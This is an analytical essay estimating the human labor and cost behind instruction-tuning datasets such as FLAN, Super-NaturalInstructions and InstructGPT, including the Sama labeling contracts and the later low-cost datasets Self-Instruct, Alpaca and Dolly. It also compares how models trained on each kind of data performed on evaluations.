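OpenAI has not published what it paid the people who worked on InstructGPT. The nearest figure is $15 an hour, from NBC News's *ChatGPT is powered by these contractors making $15 an hour* (2023), which is based on interviews with American contractors who had worked on OpenAI's models. The InstructGPT workers were spread over at least ten countries, so their average pay may have been lower.

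Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, cite public estimates of $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation of all kinds. Their calculations use $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

The estimates below use rates of $15 and $50 an hour. The $50 rate fits FLAN and Natural Instructions better, because researchers and graduate students did most of the work on them. Dividing the $15 column by three gives the cost at $5 an hour.

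### Hours for each project

| Project | Items (all published) | Time per item | Hours | At $15 an hour | At $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 620 templates | 10–30 minutes (assumed) | 100–310 | $1,600–$4,700 | $5,200–$16,000 |
| PromptSource, including T0's templates | 2,052 templates | 10–30 minutes (assumed) | 340–1,030 | $5,100–$15,000 | $17,000–$51,000 |
| Natural Instructions | 61 tasks | 6–34 hours (published estimate) | 370–2,070 | $5,500–$31,000 | $18,000–$104,000 |
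| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 tasks | 3–10 hours (assumed) | 4,800–16,200 | $73,000–$242,000 | $242,000–$808,000 |
| OpenAI's 2020 summarization project | 64,832 comparisons | 3–6 minutes (assumed) | 3,200–6,500 | $49,000–$97,000 | $162,000–$324,000 |
| WebGPT | 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons | 15 and 10 minutes (published) | 5,140 | $77,000 | $257,000 |
| InstructGPT | 14,378 demonstration items and 51,094 ranking tasks | 5–15 minutes (assumed) | 5,500–16,400 | $82,000–$246,000 | $273,000–$818,000 |

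Ten minutes is enough to reword an existing template and check it on a few records, and thirty is enough to read a dataset's description, write its first template and answer a reviewer. If each template took between ten and thirty minutes, PromptSource's almost 50 contributors worked an average of 7 to 21 hours each, which is plausible for volunteers who had a hackathon and several months. The 313 or so templates that trained the main T0 model account for only 50 to 160 of the total hours.

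The range for Super-NaturalInstructions is the least certain. Mishra and colleagues estimated 6 to 34 hours for a Natural Instructions task, which would give a total of 9,700 to 55,000 hours. That is probably too many, because their upper figure includes 24 hours of data extraction and many of the later tasks came from public datasets that were already organized. The range instead assumes 3 to 10 hours per task. The lower figure reflects the shorter schema and the many near-identical tasks, and the upper one allows 1.5 hours for extraction and 8.5 for all the other steps.

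That comes to 55 to 184 hours for each of the 88 contributors. The upper figure is more than a month of full-time work, which is a lot for a student's class project, so the true total is probably nearer the bottom of the range. The crowdworkers' roughly 3,000 reviews would add about 500 hours at ten minutes each.

The range for the summarization project fits the "thousands of labeler hours" that its researchers reported.

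Volunteers did much of the work on T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, so the dollar columns for these two projects show what their hours would have cost at the going rate. By that measure, Super-NaturalInstructions took roughly as much labor as InstructGPT.

### InstructGPT from the floor up

The demonstrations total about 623,000 tokens, or roughly 470,000 words. Typing them without pause at 30 words a minute, the speed Kandpal and Raffel assume, would take 260 hours, or about one minute per item. This is a lower limit on the time needed to write them.

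Writing a good answer takes longer than typing it, because the contractor also has to read the prompt, work out what the user wants and sometimes check a fact. At 5 to 15 minutes an item, writing the demonstrations takes 1,200 to 3,600 hours, five to fourteen times as long as the typing alone.

Rankings account for the larger part of the labor, at 4,300 to 12,800 hours. Five minutes is close to the minimum for one ranking. Prompts in the ranking set average about 200 tokens, or 150 words. If the contractor sees six answers of about 66 words each, the average length of a demonstration on a customer's prompt, reading everything once at 240 words a minute takes a little over two minutes. The contractor also has to rate each answer and answer eight yes-or-no questions about it. Those 54 decisions take nearly three minutes at three seconds each. The total is about five minutes, not counting the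 time to put the answers in order.

At WebGPT's published times of 15 minutes for a demonstration and 10 for a ranking, the total is instead 12,100 hours, or $182,000 at $15 an hour. WebGPT's contractors had to research on the web and check references, which made each item take longer. But they compared only two answers at a time, while InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine. It is hard to tell which difference matters more.

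#### How far the resampled items inflate the total

Treating every demonstration item as written separately overstates the work, since many share one few-shot instruction. But contractor-written prompts supplied only 12,845 of the 65,472 items, or just under 20%. Even if those items had taken no time to produce, the total would fall only to between 4,400 and 13,200 hours.

A less extreme assumption is that each instruction yielded five items and took 5 to 15 minutes to write, including the examples. The demonstrations would then take 340 to 1,030 hours instead of 1,200 to 3,600, and the whole dataset would take 4,600 to 13,800 hours. This total is 16% lower than the one in the table, a small difference compared with the threefold uncertainty about the minutes per item.

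#### What the item counts leave out

Counting other omitted work would raise the estimate. Contractors wrote 10,111 of the prompts in the ranking data (training and validation), but the formula counts only the time spent ranking the answers. At five minutes each, writing those prompts would add about 840 hours, or less if OpenAI reused some from the demonstration set. The formula also omits the final evaluations. Ranking the answers to each of the 3,196 test prompts once would add another 270 to 800 hours, and OpenAI compared many models. Screening and training contractors would add more hours, as would discarded work.

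The size of the team gives a rough ceiling on labor cost. Forty people working full time provide 1,600 hours a week, enough to produce the whole dataset in three and a half to ten weeks, but the project lasted more than a year. A full year of work by all 40 would come to about 80,000 hours, or $1.2 million at $15 an hour. The team probably was not at full strength throughout, and some of its work went into evaluations or data that OpenAI did not use, so the true wage bill lies between the table's figures and this ceiling.

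#### The price of a second opinion

Using three contractors per ranking instead of the usual one would have required another 8,500 to 25,500 hours, or $128,000 to $383,000 at $15 an hour. By the rough model given earlier, this might have more than halved the labeling errors. The extra expense would have been small for a company that had trained GPT-3, but it would have more than doubled the cost of the data. The work would also have taken a 40-person team another 5 to 16 weeks, so the delay may have mattered as much as the money.

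#### Researchers' time

The table also excludes the salaries of the people who ran the project. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, eight of them marked as primary. If those eight each spent half a year on the work and cost OpenAI $200,000 a year, their time came to $800,000, more than three times the highest estimate of contractors' pay at $15 an hour. The half year and the salary are both assumptions, and the salary is probably low for OpenAI. Researchers spent time writing instructions, screening people and answering questions in a chat room, so a group that budgeted only for hourly wages would have underestimated the cost of copying the project.

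Prompting GPT-3 to follow instructions was an alternative that needed almost no labor. Two of the authors each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would do this, and they used the better one to create a stronger GPT-3 baseline.

### The Sama contracts

OpenAI bought a different kind of labeling in the same period, and its price has been published. Billy Perrigo (2023), in Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that in late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total with Sama, an outsourcing company. Sama's employees in Kenya read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech and labeled them by type. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects such text, not as demonstrations or rankings.

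OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax.

Workers told Perrigo they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. At $12.50 an hour, OpenAI would have paid 45 to 75 cents a passage by the workers' count and about $1.60 by Sama's.

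In these figures, the client's hourly price is at least six times the worker's wage. InstructGPT's contractors came from Upwork and Scale AI, whose fees are unknown, so an estimate based on wages may be well below what OpenAI paid. At Sama's rate of $12.50 an hour, InstructGPT's data would have cost $68,000 to $205,000, close to the table's estimate at $15.

The full $200,000 would have paid for 16,000 hours, about the upper estimate for InstructGPT's dataset. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, and OpenAI told Time that the contracts came to about $150,000.

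### Labor beside compute

Comparing wages with compute requires a dollar price for the compute. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and its RLHF took 60. Chuan Li (2020) of the cloud company Lambda estimated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that one training run of GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million on Nvidia V100 processors rented at $1.50 an hour, or about $1,260 per petaflop/s-day. The estimate excludes staff, failed runs and experiments. OpenAI's actual bill is unknown.

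At that price, the supervised fine-tuning run cost about $6,200 and the RLHF run about $76,000, or $82,000 together. The lower estimate for contractors' pay at $15 an hour is also $82,000. At $3.85 an hour, the contractors would have cost $21,000 to $63,000, less than the compute, so it isn't clear whether labor or compute cost more.

Ouyang and colleagues also used compute to test five learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, for supervised fine-tuning of their largest model. Five complete runs would have cost about $31,000. Their reward model had only 6 billion parameters, which saved compute. They chose that size partly because larger reward models were unstable in training.

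RLHF replaces human labor with compute by having a reward model score the answers during training. The model wrote about 256,000 answers to roughly 31,000 different prompts during the run, and the reward model scored all of them. People would have needed nearly 4,300 hours to score them at one minute each, as long as the lower estimate for all the contractors' rankings. OpenAI would have had to pay for those hours again in every run.

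Fine-tuning compute and contractors' pay were both small compared with the cost of training GPT-3, which Li estimated at $4.6 million. At $15 an hour, the data cost between 2% and 5% of that amount. Contractors would have had to earn at least $280 an hour for the data to cost as much as the training run. Even a year's pay for all 40 people, a rough upper limit, is about a quarter of Li's estimate.

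Ouyang and colleagues reach the same conclusion without giving dollar amounts. They write that collecting the data and running the training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. They argue that, for their customers' requests, improving an existing model this way was a better use of money than training a larger one. This comparison holds for a company that already owns GPT-3, but a university group without a base model would have needed a much larger budget, and human data would have been a minor part of it.

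### Why replacement cost reverses the ranking

By contrast, Kandpal and Raffel argue that training data should be the most expensive part of a language model, costing 10 to 1,000 times as much as compute. They are writing about pretraining text, most of which developers get from the web without paying for it.

They estimate its replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to have people produce an equally useful dataset from nothing. The method has three steps:

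1. Take the approximate number of words in the dataset, ignoring their quality.
2. Divide by 30 words a minute to get the writing time.
3. Multiply the hours by $3.85.

This method prices a thousand words at about $2.14, a 2,000-word blog post at $4, and a 70,000-word novel at $150. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures so that a more realistic estimate would only strengthen their argument. They price the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing, or nearly 400 times as much. At their assumed speed, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it "took considerably longer".

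Kandpal and Raffel compared the data costs with estimated training costs for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. The training costs cover hardware and energy, and for a few models staff salaries. By these estimates, the data cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-V3 ratio is above the range given in their summary.

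Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or some 225 billion words. By the same method, writing that much would take 125 million hours and cost about $480 million, roughly a hundred times Li's estimate of the compute cost.

| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings, at $15 an hour | $82,000–$246,000 |
| Compute for InstructGPT's final fine-tuning runs | $82,000 |
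| Compute for training GPT-3 | $4.6 million |
| Writing GPT-3's training text again, at $3.85 an hour | $480 million |

The two rankings are compatible because they concern different data. OpenAI paid contractors to write InstructGPT's demonstrations, which have about 470,000 words. GPT-3's training text has nearly 500,000 times as many, and people had written most of it before OpenAI collected it. Ouyang and colleagues compared what their company spent, while Kandpal and Raffel estimated the value of work that companies did not pay for.

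The replacement method suits instruction data poorly because most of the labor is reading and judging. It would value all of InstructGPT's demonstrations at about $1,000 and the rankings at nothing, since contractors who rank answers type no text.

Replacement cost is more informative for the template collections, which reused answers from existing datasets. FLAN used at most 1.86 million records. SQuAD's questions cost at least 12 cents each and DROP's about 62 cents, so replacing every record at those prices would cost between roughly $220,000 and $1.2 million. The estimate is loose because a sentiment label costs less than a DROP question and a professional translation costs more. But it is many times the few thousand dollars' worth of labor that went into FLAN's templates, and probably more than OpenAI paid its contractors for InstructGPT's data.

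#### Objections to the estimate

The $480 million figure assumes that a developer who had to pay for text would want as much of it as one who gets it free. A paying developer would probably buy far less text and choose it more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel themselves call for research on how to divide a fixed budget between data and compute, implicitly conceding that a paying developer would not choose today's datasets. Their result is better read as an estimate of the value of the labor in existing datasets than as a forecast of what a model would cost if developers had to pay for text.

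They also discuss objections to their moral claim that developers should pay the writers. One compares a model to a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, uses what they learned to speed up their company's products and gets a raise. Few people would say the engineer owes the blogger money. Another is that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train large models. Their figures support this worry. For eight of the ten companies they examined, the estimated cost of the training data was more than 10% of annual revenue, and for three it exceeded annual revenue.

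Both objections concern who, if anyone, should pay for the work, so neither changes the estimate of the hours it took.

### Human data as a large expense

Since 2022, AI companies' spending on human data has grown far beyond what InstructGPT's data cost. Reuters reported from unnamed sources that Google had spent about $150 million on Scale AI's services in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025 (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, 2025). The 2024 amount, which one customer paid to one supplier, is about 600 times the upper estimate for InstructGPT's data at $15 an hour.

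Scale had revenue of $870 million in 2024, and its competitor Surge AI had more than $1 billion, according to another Reuters report, *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion capital raise* (2025). Both were among the companies that supplied contractors to OpenAI's early projects. Their revenue includes other work, such as labeling images, and the companies' margins, so it does not measure wages.

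Hourly pay has risen too, because developers now hire doctors, lawyers and engineers to write and check material that a general contractor could not. TechCrunch reported in *Mercor quintuples valuation to $10B with $350M Series C* (2025) that Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI companies, was paying them more than $1.5 million a day at an average of over $85 an hour. Those figures imply about 17,600 hours of work a day, more than the upper estimate of 16,400 hours for the whole InstructGPT dataset.

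## How models trained on each kind of data compared

Two tests from 2022 had opposite results on which kind of data trained better models. In OpenAI's test, InstructGPT beat models trained on FLAN's and T0's data. In the other, a much smaller model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions beat InstructGPT.

### OpenAI's test of the FLAN and T0 data

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0's larger data mixture, T0++. They did not test the original FLAN and T0 models, which started from different base models. By their count, FLAN had 1.2 million examples and T0++ had 96 million, so they sampled about one million examples from T0++.

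The researchers tried two training setups for each dataset and saved copies of the model along the way. The 6-billion-parameter reward model scored each copy's answers to a set of validation prompts, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring copy for each dataset, which in both cases had seen 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more training would probably not have helped.

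Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT's answer over FLAN's 78 ± 4% of the time and over T0's 79 ± 4%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so the one-point difference between FLAN and T0 is within the margin of error. Intervals that wide correspond to roughly 400 independent comparisons per model.

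Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time. They preferred them 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given introductory text that an author had found in an hour. Ouyang and colleagues conclude from ratings on a 1-to-7 scale that the FLAN and T0 models, trained on a million academic examples, were about as good on these customers' requests as GPT-3 with this text.

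### Why the paper has two sets of percentages

The introduction to the InstructGPT paper reports win rates of 73.4 ± 2% for InstructGPT, 29.8 ± 2% for the FLAN model and 26.8 ± 2% for the T0 model, all against a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues chose this SFT model as the baseline because its results were near the middle of the range.

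| Model | How often contractors preferred it to the SFT model | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN's data | 29.8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 26.8% | 79% |

The 73.4% figure is InstructGPT's win rate against the baseline, not against the FLAN and T0 models. The direct comparison results also can't be calculated from the first column. If each model had a fixed score, and the formula OpenAI used for its reward model converted score differences into preference rates, the first column would imply that InstructGPT beats the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%. The rates in the direct comparisons were nine points lower. A single score per model cannot capture how contractors' preferences vary from prompt to prompt, and the paper does not explain how it counted ties.

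The introduction also describes the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the SFT model. Win rates below 30% look like more than a slight gap, although the gap would be smaller if the paper counted ties as losses.

### How much of the gap comes from the data

InstructGPT differs from the FLAN and T0 models in both its data and its RLHF stage, so the 78% and 79% figures reflect the effects of both. The SFT model helps separate these effects because, like the FLAN and T0 models, it is a GPT-3 model fine-tuned only to imitate example answers.

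Assuming there were no ties, contractors preferred the SFT model to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. Replacing the academic data with demonstrations therefore improved the model roughly as much as adding rankings and RLHF did.

The SFT model achieved this with 12,725 training items, about one-seventieth of the 896,000 examples that the FLAN and T0 models were trained on. Its training went through those items 16 times, for a total of about 204,000 examples, which is still less than a quarter of 896,000. Training settings may explain a little of its lead, because Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates for it and tuned the number of passes through the data.

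The SFT model's lead may not be due to customers' prompts, since contractors wrote most of the prompts in its demonstration data. The lead does show that mostly invented prompts, with answers written to go with them, can prepare a model for real requests better than academic datasets can. Some of the invented prompts, though, drew on waitlist applications.

Most prompts in the next stage came from customers, but the training method also changed, so any gain could have come from the rankings, the reinforcement learning or the prompts. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the prompts by training two SFT models on equal numbers of demonstrations, one on responses to contractors' prompts and the other on responses to customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report no such test.

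### Weak points in the test

The judges came from the team that had produced InstructGPT's training data. They had learned OpenAI's standards for a good answer, and their work had trained the model to meet them. They might therefore give a low rating to a FLAN answer that would satisfy an academic grader, such as a bare "yes".

Using OpenAI's reward model to choose checkpoints (saved copies of a model) is less worrying. The reward model predicts what these contractors like, so it probably helped the FLAN and T0 models by picking versions that did well in this test. InstructGPT had a much larger advantage from the reward model, because its last training stage directly optimized for high scores from it.

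The test prompts are a more serious problem. Customers wrote them for early InstructGPT models, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put the GPT-3 baselines at a disadvantage. When they repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3 models, the results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

The second, unscreened group of contractors also judged the answers, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose rankings they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and their accuracy was less than three percentage points lower for other contractors.

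The paper's text reports both checks for the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3, but not for the comparison with FLAN and T0. The second group of labelers came from the same vendors as the first and worked for the same client. Nobody asked the customers who wrote the prompts which answer they would have wanted.

### InstructGPT on academic tests

OpenAI's own results already showed that its training could hurt performance on academic tasks. The table compares three 175-billion-parameter models on prompts without solved examples. The DROP and SQuADv2 scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

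| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (arithmetic and counting over a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation), % correct | 78.1 | 75.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (language inference), % correct | 56.3 | 57.0 | 66.8 |

Nearly all of the loss on DROP occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any RLHF. The scoring may explain part of it, because a correct answer written as a full sentence shares a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference answer. The published table has no scores for the FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better on these tests.

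### Tk-Instruct against InstructGPT

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5, the base model for T0, on Super-NaturalInstructions and called the result Tk-Instruct. Training took four hours on Google's processors and covered about a million examples, roughly as many as OpenAI had used for its models trained on FLAN and T0.

Super-NaturalInstructions held out 12 task categories for testing, including language inference, word analogy and keyword tagging, and removed any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. This left 757 training tasks and 119 English test tasks. Every model received the task definition and two solved examples before each input, and the researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

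| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a solved example | – | 28.5 |
| T5, no instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves (estimated upper limit) | 11 billion | 74.3 |

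Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points with one-sixteenth of the parameters, and it led in all 12 categories. In a human evaluation on 60 of the tasks, crowdworkers rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time. On 35 tasks in other languages, a multilingual version scored 66.1. InstructGPT scored 52.8, only slightly above the 50.3 achieved by copying an answer from a solved example.

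This test also has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on only 20 inputs per task to save money, compared with up to 100 for Tk-Instruct. They could not check whether OpenAI's training data overlapped with the test tasks, but any overlap would have helped InstructGPT, so it can't explain the result.

The InstructGPT in this test was also a different model from the one that beat FLAN and T0. Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-001, an engine on OpenAI's API. According to *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same lead author, OpenAI had made that engine by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, without the reinforcement learning described by Ouyang and colleagues. Tk-Instruct therefore did not beat the full InstructGPT method. The ranking still reversed, because contractors had also preferred OpenAI's demonstration-only model to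 the FLAN and T0 models.

### The format of the prompt

Tk-Instruct had another advantage because its training prompts had the same layout as the test prompts, with a definition, two examples, then the input. To measure the effect of layout, Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter versions on different layouts and tested each on all of them.

| Training prompts contained | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
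|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained only on examples lost 27 points when it was given only a definition. The model trained on both definitions and examples kept most of its performance under every layout. T0 beat its base model by only two points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the same kind of mismatch limited T0, because its training instructions have a very different style.

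### One base model, different data

Tk-Instruct and InstructGPT differ in base model as well as data. *SELF-INSTRUCT* made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning GPT-3 on a sample of 50,000 examples from T0's data and, separately, on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions. It tested the models on the same 119 English tasks, this time with only the task definition in the prompt.

| Model | ROUGE-L, definition only |
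|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| T0 (11 billion parameters) | 33.1 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 37.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion parameters) | 46.0 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |

With the same base model, training on Super-NaturalInstructions instead of T0's data raised the score by 11.6 points. The researchers attribute the advantage to similar style and formatting in the training and test instructions. Replacing the 11-billion-parameter T5 with GPT-3 raised the score by 3.5 points with one dataset and 4.8 with the other. Those differences are only a rough guide to the effect of size, because the two base models also differ in design and the smaller models trained on more examples.

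Without solved examples in the prompt, Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT fell from 9.9 points to 5.2. GPT-3 did much worse, usually producing irrelevant and repetitive text. Its score of 45.0 in the earlier test had depended on the two examples in the prompt, which gave it a pattern to continue.

The researchers left OpenAI's newer engines out of this benchmark because those engines had probably been trained on the test tasks through OpenAI's latest user data. When a customer runs a public benchmark through a company's API, the test tasks can become training data for the company's next model.

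Self-Instruct also tested the models on new instructions written to resemble user requests, with people judging the answers. The order was the reverse of that on academic tasks. The GPT-3 models trained on public datasets did much worse than one trained on tasks that GPT-3 had generated, which finished about five percentage points behind InstructGPT.

### Matching the data to the use

In both main tests, the better-performing model had trained on data from the same source as the test, so neither result establishes that one kind of data is better in general. InstructGPT was tested on familiar kinds of request from new customers. Tk-Instruct was tested on new categories of task, which is harder, but they came from the same collection as its training data and had the same writing style and layout.

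Instruction tuning helped even on tasks unlike the training data. GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN or T0 data did better than plain GPT-3 on customers' prompts, and InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by seven points on academic tasks with solved examples. Part of what a model learns from instruction tuning seems to carry over to any request, such as answering instead of continuing the text. The rest depends on whether the training examples resemble the eventual use in subject, wording and expected length of answer.

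A developer's choice of data in 2022 therefore depended on the product. A system for labeling documents or extracting keywords could do very well with public task collections and a model small enough for a university to train, but a general assistant needed data closer to what people would ask of it.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the broadest instruction-following model would combine both kinds of data. Their project included a small, accidental test of mixing them. They started the InstructGPT reward model, "mostly for historical reasons", from a GPT-3 already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including DROP. Starting from an ordinary GPT-3 or from an SFT model gave similar results.

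## Later datasets made with little human labor

From late 2022, several groups built instruction-following models with far less paid work than OpenAI had used. Their results help to show how much of the earlier labor was necessary. But conditions had changed since 2020 in three ways, each of which can make the earlier labor look more wasteful than it was:

- **Stronger base models.** A newer base model may need fewer examples before it follows instructions.
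- **Borrowed answers.** Some groups had an OpenAI model write their training answers, so they benefited from the contractors' work without paying for it.
- **Web text after 2022.** Newer base models may have seen conversations with ChatGPT in their training text and learned from them how an assistant replies.

### Self-Instruct and the original GPT-3

Self-Instruct, from December 2022, comes closest to a controlled test because it started from GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI had in 2020. Wang and colleagues and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example, and GPT-3 produced everything else:

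1. Software put eight instructions into a numbered list, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list.
2. GPT-3 sorted each new instruction into classification or other tasks, guided by 31 solved cases.
3. GPT-3 wrote inputs and answers. For classification it chose the label first and then wrote an input to fit, because otherwise it favored one label. Asked for examples of grammar checking, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
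4. Software removed instructions that closely resembled existing ones, mentioned images, or had other obvious faults. The rest joined the pool for the next round.

The first step takes advantage of GPT-3's habit of following a request with more requests.

The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 inputs and answers. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Wang and colleagues used the data anyway because even wrong answers usually had the right format.

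Generating the Self-Instruct data cost about $600 at OpenAI's prices, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it cost $338. If each seed task took 5 to 15 minutes to write, all of them would have taken 15 to 44 hours. At the same rate, InstructGPT's demonstrations would have taken 1,200 to 3,600 hours.

The resulting model scored 39.9 in ROUGE-L on the 119 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, less than a point behind text-davinci-001, OpenAI's demonstration-trained model. The five-point gap on user-style requests was measured on 252 tasks that the researchers wrote, covering uses such as email and social media. Two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one, and answers with minor flaws counted as acceptable.

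So in late 2022, with a few dozen hours of writing and less than $1,000, researchers came close to matching the results OpenAI had achieved with its demonstrations on the same base model. None of the three confounds applies, because GPT-3 came out before ChatGPT and generated its own answers. The researchers did benefit from hindsight, since they knew that instruction tuning worked and wrote their seed tasks after people had spent two years finding uses for GPT-3.

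The comparison is also limited to OpenAI's early model. The company's later engines, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did better on the 252 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that human annotators or a reward model could improve their data.

Ratings rose as the researchers trained on more of the generated instructions, but almost leveled off after 16,000. When they kept the instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers, the fine-tuned GPT-3 did 10% better. Because the base model stayed the same, that gain is a rough measure of how much the other model's answers helped.

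### Alpaca and answers from an OpenAI model

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) had text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 instructions with answers, starting from Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks, for less than $500. That is under a cent per example, while a demonstration that takes a contractor 5 to 15 minutes costs $1.25 to $3.75 at $15 an hour. In its notes on the code, the team attributes the low cost mostly to requesting 20 instructions at a time, and adds that it generated one example per instruction instead of two or three.

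The researchers produced Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost less than $100. Five student authors then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the 95% margin of error on its win rate is about seven percentage points.

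The $600 total excludes the cost of training LLaMA and developing text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Alpaca even had text-davinci-003's habits, such as giving shorter answers than ChatGPT. The $600 is therefore the cost of copying an existing instruction-following model, which a group could do in 2023 but not in 2020, when there was no such model to copy.

The software company Databricks trained its first Dolly model on Alpaca's data but started from an older base model, GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and was almost two years old. Databricks put the training cost at under $30. Willison wrote in *Hello Dolly*, a note on his programming weblog, that the tuning turned a model that was very hard to interact with into something much more like ChatGPT. His account is an impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a recent base model was not essential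 for this kind of behavior. The answers in Alpaca's data remain a confound because they were borrowed from another model.

Models could also stand in for the people who compare answers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), from Stanford CRFM, the research center behind Alpaca, used models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT for this, at one forty-fifth of the cost of crowdworkers.

### Style without ability

Alpaca's near-tie with text-davinci-003 was based on readers' preferences. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined what such preferences miss. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. They paid OpenAI nothing for the conversations because people had already posted them online.

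About 70 crowdworkers, paid roughly $15 an hour, compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The gain disappeared on tests with right answers, which consisted of exam questions from many subjects, factual questions people had typed into Google, and programming problems. Training on the conversations did not raise accuracy above the base model's on any of these tests, and on some of them more training data lowered it. Accuracy rose steadily with larger base models.

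In one of their examples, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was entirely wrong. A crowdworker without training in the subject would have trouble judging which answer was more accurate.

Imitation did work on a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of the factual questions, starting from ten real ones. A model trained on these examples improved sharply and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The researchers conclude that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks by imitation would take an enormous and much more varied dataset, and that building better base models is more promising.

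Human-written demonstrations probably have the same limit, although Gudibande and colleagues did not test them. InstructGPT's demonstrations contain about 470,000 words, far too few to teach a model much about the world. This fits OpenAI's description of the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Preference tests, including OpenAI's, may therefore overstate how much more able a tuned model is than its base model.

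### Employees and volunteers

OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing products. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that this kept the company from offering its first Dolly for commercial use. Databricks then held a contest among its 5,000 employees to write new data. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) quotes Ghodsi comparing the task to "reverse Jeopardy".

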